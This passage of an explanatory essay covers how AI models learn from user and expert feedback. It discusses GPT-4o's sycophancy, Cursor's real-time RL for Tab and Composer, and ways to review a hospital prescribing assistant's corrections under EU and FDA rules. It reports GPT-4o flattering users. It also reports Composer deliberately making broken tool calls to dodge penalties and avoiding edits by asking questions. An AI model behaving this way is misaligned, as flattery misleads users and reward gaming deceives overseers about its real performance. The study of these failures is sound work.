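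A calculation shows how that can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model could give a frank or flattering answer. The scores and weights are invented, because OpenAI gives none.

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
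| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the flattering answer once the thumbs ratings carry more than a third of the total weight. Up to that point, adding them does not change which answer training favours, so a developer might conclude that they are harmless. Two separate changes could each shift 20% of the weight towards agreeable answers and pass every test alone, but together they would shift 40%, enough to make training favour the flattering answer. OpenAI reports a similar case in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

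Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers, not domain experts, and they worried mainly about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

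The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well when users rate it the same way. Hong and colleagues' crowd workers made a similar mistake when they tested their recognisers on photographs much like their training photographs. The testers were the only people in the process who used a different standard, and they had no figures to weigh against the trial's results.

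OpenAI monitored the released model over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that it was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can respond this way only if it has kept the old version and someone is checking the new one for problems.

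OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but unproved. The company calls it an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". It doesn't report how much more sycophantic the model became or how much weight the thumbs ratings had. Nor does it report the obvious test, which is to train the model without those ratings and compare the results. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement the company published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of this signal was new.

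Other evidence makes OpenAI's explanation more credible. Han and colleagues varied the weight given to users' heart reactions while training Meta's chatbot, and helpfulness fell as the weight rose. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most sycophancy appears before preference training, but this doesn't conflict with OpenAI's explanation, which concerns a change between two versions that had both already been through earlier training. Nobody outside OpenAI can say, however, how much of the damage the thumbs ratings caused.

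### Retraining every few hours

ChatGPT's users affected an occasional update, but programmers' reactions change Cursor's model several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) described the first such system. The Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions for the next round of training.

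In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Unlike a system that rewards only praise, this one trains the model to withhold suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers worked at the same pace, the main gain was fewer interruptions, which would probably help a busy pharmacist too.

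In March 2026 the company extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of use into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Before release, the company runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure it hasn't become noticeably worse. A comparison on live users gave these results:

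| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. But the first measure is better than a thumbs-up, because an edit that stays in the code has survived at least some further work. The programmers may also have run it, though they could still have kept code with a fault that nobody had found.

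Training twice taught the model, Composer, to avoid penalties instead of doing better work. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the company originally threw out any example with a broken call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make a broken call on purpose so that the failure wouldn't count. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

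Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. The second case supports this only weakly, because a clarifying question looks like care, and by their own account staff caught the habit by monitoring how often the model edited. Han and colleagues' heart-trained chatbot instead asked fewer questions. In both cases the reward rule determined how often the model asked, largely regardless of how often the user needed to be asked. A prescribing assistant could end up questioning the pharmacist about every order or about none.

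These teachers are closer to domain experts than Tay's or ChatGPT's were. Many presumably program for a living, and they judge work in their own field. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result, something the pharmacist often never sees.

The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their own staff work. A hospital's version would pick up local knowledge that no general model has, and any bad habits that a whole ward shares. Pathologists using RippleDown can find such a habit by reading their rules. A model whose weights change every five hours has no such list, which makes it harder both to check the model and to meet the legal duties on systems that keep learning. Kongsilp's simulated models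 also performed steadily for two weeks before some of them declined, so comparing two versions at one moment can't show how a model will behave after a year of updates.

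## Ways to oversee expert feedback

Suppose the pharmacist's objection to ibuprofen has changed the prescribing assistant, and somebody has to decide whether the change is safe. The developer can run the new version on thousands of old prescriptions and see that it proposes ibuprofen less often, but doesn't know which of those patients should have had it. The pharmacist could judge any of those cases, but sees only the next few orders on one ward. If the assistant has also stopped proposing ibuprofen for young men with sprained ankles, the pharmacist may never find out.

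Expert feedback needs checking by both developers and domain experts, because developers often can't judge whether a correction is right and experts often can't see how it affects the rest of the system. Adding another reviewer of the same kind doesn't fill the gap. In a hospital, for example, a second engineer knows no more pharmacology than the first, and a second pharmacist still sees only the orders on a ward.

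Developers' difficulty in judging unfamiliar material appears even in subjects close to computing. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 110 deliberately damaged answers about software, mathematics and logic, the checkers marked 16 as too unfamiliar to judge. AI judges don't solve this problem, because they often fail to recognize a real fix when they lack the knowledge behind it.

Someone could catch a mistake in a correction at several points, from when the pharmacist types it to the weeks after the changed model reaches other hospitals.

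### Recording who taught what

An objection such as "Not for this patient" is useless as a record without its context. A later reviewer needs the patient's details as they appeared on screen, the assistant's proposal, the model version, the name of the person who objected, and the rule or label the system derived from the objection. If a pharmacist turns out to have been working from a withdrawn guideline, the hospital can then use these records to find every correction based on it, rather than waiting for the errors to surface one by one.

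The evidence for keeping such records is mostly indirect. REALM, which estimates each annotator's expertise, requires a record of who gave each label. Agents that kept rewriting their own notes overgeneralised them, which is a reason to store the original remark beside any rule a program makes from it. The level of detail matters too. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which feedback on particular parts of a system taught it more than feedback on the whole output. A form that lets the pharmacist mark the drug, the dose or the reason would therefore probably be worth the extra click.

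These records are sensitive because they link a patient's laboratory results to a named member of staff. If a correction was one of 10,000 in a training run, the record shows that it was included, but not how much it changed the model's parameters or which later answers it affected.

### Separating taste from medicine

Some corrections should apply to everyone, while others reflect only one person's preferences. For example, a pharmacist might always delete the assistant's second paragraph just to keep answers short. If the shared model is trained on that correction, every other hospital will get shorter answers too, perhaps without the warning that the second paragraph contained.

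A language model can do the first sort of feedback, as it did for Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who kept about half of users' feedback as general. A person reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, found 7.3% of them wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge another 6.7%. That feedback came from ordinary chatbot users. Hospital corrections may be harder to sort, because many are neither fully general nor specific to one case. For example, "We don't stock that strength" can apply throughout one hospital but not at the one across town.

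The system could ask the pharmacist to choose one of four options: this patient, similar patients, this hospital or personal preference. Choosing takes a few seconds each time, and a busy pharmacist may soon start clicking whichever option comes first.

Sorting feedback by popularity would be worse. Frik and colleagues describe a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. In a hospital where most patients are adults, corrections from a children's pharmacist might look like one person's unusual preferences.

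### What a second expert finds in a sample

A second pharmacist can recognise a wrong correction that a developer would let through. Reviewing everything is expensive, so a hospital will probably review a sample. Suppose the assistant collects 1,000 corrections a month, and 3% of them are wrong. If the reviewer picks n corrections at random and recognises every error among them, the chance of finding at least one is:

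P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of corrections that are wrong. If p is 3%, the chance that a review of 20 corrections finds at least one wrong one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 99 corrections, because 0.97ⁿ must fall to 0.05. The last column of the table gives the chances for an error that occurs once in 1,000 corrections.

| Corrections reviewed | Error rate 3% | Error rate 0.1% |
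|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 2% |
| 99 | 95% | 9% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 2,995 | Almost 100% | 95% |

At five minutes each, 99 reviews take more than eight hours a month. Reviewers would find about three of the month's 30 wrong corrections, which could alert the hospital to a problem but would leave the other 27 in the data. Even if they found no errors in the 99, the error rate could still be nearly 3%.

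Reviewers make mistakes too. If the second pharmacist recognises only four out of five wrong corrections, the hospital needs 124 reviews instead of 99. Professionals also often disagree, so an objection from the reviewer doesn't prove that the first pharmacist was wrong. Showing the reviewer the case before the correction would make the second opinion more independent, though it would take longer.

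More seriously, random sampling gives every correction the same chance of review, however much harm it could do. Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. A mistaken correction that teaches the assistant "daily" counts as one error, the same as a misspelt brand name. If such a mistake occurs once in 1,000 corrections, a reviewer would have to read every correction from about three months to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

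The hospital could instead review every correction that involves a dangerous drug and sample the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 corrections involve such drugs, reviewing those and 50 others takes about as much work as the plain random sample. The chance of finding an ordinary error in the random sample falls from 95% to 78%, but a reviewer always sees the methotrexate slip. This works only for dangers somebody has thought to list, so the random sample is still necessary.

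### Giving reliable teachers more weight

When pharmacists disagree, a program could give more weight to the more reliable ones. Suppose a kidney specialist who has been right in 95% of past disputes about two drugs disagrees with three colleagues who have each been right in 70%. The specialist's vote carries odds of 19 to 1. Each colleague's vote carries odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, and all three together carry about 12.7 to 1 if their mistakes are independent. The program should therefore follow the specialist, whereas a majority vote would favor the three colleagues.

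Independence is a strong assumption for colleagues who trained at the same school and work from the same handbook. If they share a mistaken belief, their votes amount to one. If the specialist's knowledge is out of date, giving the specialist's feedback extra weight spreads the error faster. The best experimental support comes from REALM, which lost its advantage when the raters were about equally good, as the staff of one pharmacy may be.

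Reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. On 20 test cases, a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time gets a perfect score in 36% of attempts, and one who is right 90% of the time does so in 12%. Twenty cases therefore can't separate them with much confidence, and each subject needs its own set. The tests also need correct answers to score against. If those come from the majority, an expert who follows a new guideline that the others haven't read will get a low score.

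### Testing, releasing and taking back

Tests on fixed cases can catch unintended changes to the model that the pharmacist can't see. Before each release, the developer runs the changed model on prescriptions whose answers experts have already agreed on, much as the ripple-down rules method checks each new rule against stored cases. If the assistant now withholds ibuprofen from the man with the sprained ankle, the developer can stop the release.

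An overall score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose patients over 80 make up 5% of the test, and accuracy on them falls from 95% to 75% while accuracy on everyone else stays at 95%. Overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 94%. The developer has to score each important group separately, and needs a pharmacist to identify the groups.

Experts have to spend time writing the cases and also keeping them current, because a test based on last year's guideline will penalise a correct update. A test also finds only the faults it covers. OpenAI says that before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and that it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when nobody can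 measure them exactly and trials with users look good. This gives expert testers' unease a formal role in release decisions, but a mistaken hunch could delay a good update.

Next, the developer can release the new version to a few wards before the rest, so that fewer patients are exposed to a fault that the tests missed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that previews with selected business customers can reveal a field's particular needs that are hard to reproduce in other tests. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series.

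A small trial release still misses rare faults. If an update causes one dangerous proposal in 10,000 orders, a trial covering 500 orders has about a 5% chance of producing one. The trial also needs a better measure than the reactions that trained the model. The lack of such a measure was one of the flaws in OpenAI's trial.

After full release, monitoring has to cover more than the system that changed. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor retrains its system and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system is unchanged, but it now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on. Its alarms may get worse even though monitoring the first system alone would show an improvement.

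Monitoring also has to include outcomes, because people often thank a system without knowing it has failed them. For the prescribing assistant, that might mean checking patients' kidney function a week later. This takes more work than counting accepted proposals, and some patients will have gone home by then.

If monitoring finds a fault, the developer can restore an earlier version of the model if one was saved. But if the system learns every day and the hospital notices on day 60 that a bad lesson went in on day 10, going back to day 9 also discards 50 days of good corrections. The developer could instead retrain on everything except the bad lesson, but only with a record of what the model learned from and when. Neither method undoes orders that doctors have already signed.

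### European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system its provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI products, and safety components of products, that fall under EU safety legislation and need a third-party assessment. The pharmacist's assistant would probably be high-risk because it would count as a medical device that needs such an assessment. A general chatbot that the pharmacist consults on the side might not be, even if it learns from the conversation.

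The core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), this amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act began |
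| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Core duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Core duties begin for high-risk products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act applies to other systems on the market before their compliance date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An assistant that a company starts selling in 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act for years. It is unclear whether steady learning from corrections eventually amounts to a significant design change.

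The Act's most direct rule on learning is in Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must prevent feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or at least minimize that risk. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against one group and becomes more biased by training on its own past recommendations.

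The rule would cover a prescribing assistant that learns from every accepted order, because a tired pharmacist who accepts a bad proposal feeds the assistant's own output back to it. The rule fits a mistaken correction less well, since that error starts with the pharmacist. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people, which fits that case better. Its rule on data poisoning would not obviously help, because it appears under a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", and the pharmacist is an authorised user. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally.

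The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The pharmacist exercises this kind of oversight by rejecting ibuprofen. Article 14 does not address what happens after the override, but in a learning system the override is also a training example. The article requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, so it does not require anyone to check what the pharmacist taught the system.

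A provider must normally get a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* page exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This might include a correction that the system saves to a memory file, though the text doesn't mention such files.

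CERRE concludes that a system can learn from users' feedback without a new assessment if the provider anticipated and assessed that learning, and if the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. This gives providers a reason to set wide limits. A limit on overall accuracy alone would not catch the drop among patients over 80.

A hospital that retrains the assistant on its own pharmacists' corrections becomes the provider, with the provider's legal duties, if the retraining counts as a substantial modification. CERRE lists further training on new human feedback among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and recommends that official guidance give examples of changes that count as substantial modifications. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

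The monitoring duty is the broadest. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. That would cover CERRE's two hospital systems. Article 72 is not in the postponed part of the Act, but providers use the monitoring to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little effect on medical devices before August 2028. The amending law also replaced the planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one. A bad correction matters under this article once it affects performance, and a provider can comply without reading any corrections.

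### Changes agreed in advance in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes in advance. With this plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a new submission each time it wants to make a significant change to a device already on the market, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

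The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. An edition from December 2024 is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

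The manufacturer of the prescribing assistant might propose a plan to retrain it monthly on pharmacists' corrections about painkillers. The plan could require a second pharmacist to review every correction involving a dangerous drug, and allow the manufacturer to release the new version only if it remains accurate for each age group and level of kidney function. Teaching the assistant to handle cancer drugs would fall outside this plan and might need a new submission.

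Informal teaching can come under such a plan, but only if the software counts as a device and the manufacturer chooses to include this kind of learning. According to the McDermott Will & Emery summary, the 2023 draft covered changes the software makes automatically as well as those made with human input. In either case, the plan governs the change to the device. Whether anyone checks the pharmacist's remark that contributed to the change depends on the method the manufacturer proposed.

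European and American regulators take a similar approach. A company may let its system learn without seeking approval each time if the company can specify in advance what the system will learn and how the company will check that the result is safe. This works well for planned monthly updates but badly for informal teaching, because much of the value of an expert's remark comes from its being unexpected.

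### No standard for the feedback form

The frameworks of NIST, the American standards institute, cover risk management across a system's life, and feedback could help companies meet the EU's monitoring duty, but neither set of rules includes a design for the form the pharmacist fills in. Microsoft's guidelines encourage detailed feedback but don't include a method for getting it. Frik and colleagues, in their study with eBay, looked for guidance and found no official standards for making feedback tools easy to find, understandable, protective of privacy and useful to the people who receive the feedback.

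Frik and colleagues examined 32 products that ask users for feedback on generative AI. They also had 24 eBay employees rate a selection of feedback tools, and tested their own prototype with 13 American buyers and sellers. Common faults were hard-to-find feedback forms, unclear wording and little thought for what users gain from replying. The participants were eBay staff and customers, so the study can't show what experts in other fields, such as hospital pharmacists, need.

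Professionals would also want to know whether a remark will train a shared model, who will read it and whether it led to any changes. They may also need a place to discuss disagreements. Frik and colleagues cite an analysis of survey responses about ChatGPT's feedback buttons, which found that the design encourages quick, frequent reactions and discourages discussion among users. Two pharmacists who disagree about a painkiller can each click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they can't use the buttons to resolve their disagreement.

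### How tight the review should be

The argument for tight review is that one mistake can spread widely. A pharmacist who gives bad advice harms the patients on one ward, but a shared model can repeat the same advice in every hospital that uses it. One bad lesson was often enough to ruin Kongsilp's simulated models, and a malicious user's ratings can change a model's answers for everyone. Patients bear the consequences but have no part in the teaching and no way to object to it.

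However, direct teaching works largely because it is quick. A pathologist can add a ripple-down rule in a minute or two and see the result at once. If a colleague has to approve each rule, the work at least doubles, and the pathologist may have forgotten the case by the time the colleague responds. The people who taught Sophie to bake stopped clicking on objects once they saw that it made no difference, and a pharmacist whose corrections wait a month for review might also give up.

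Review can also make people less candid. If a hospital records who made each correction and uses the corrections to score staff on reliability, staff have a reason to correct only what they are sure of and to keep quiet when the assistant repeats a senior colleague's mistake. One of the data workers Dzieza interviewed hid his overtime for much the same reason. He was a gig worker with little job security, and pharmacists may be more willing to speak up. But if staff do hold back, the reviewers' sample will look cleaner while the assistant gets worse, because reviewers can't sample corrections that nobody made.

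It seems better to give corrections more scrutiny the more widely they apply. The pharmacist's change to this woman's order has to take effect immediately, without anyone's permission. A note that affects other patients on the ward could take effect the same day, and a colleague could review it within the week. Only a correction to the shared model needs the full sequence of sampling, fixed tests and staged release, and a delay of some weeks there does little harm because the ward already has its note. Keeping reliability scores from managers would give experts one less reason to stay silent.

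A reviewer from the same ward would probably miss a bad habit that the whole ward shares. If everyone there underdoses elderly patients out of caution, the reviewer will approve the note, and the assistant will soon underdose them too. A reviewer from another hospital would be more likely to notice, but would need longer to understand the ward's patients.
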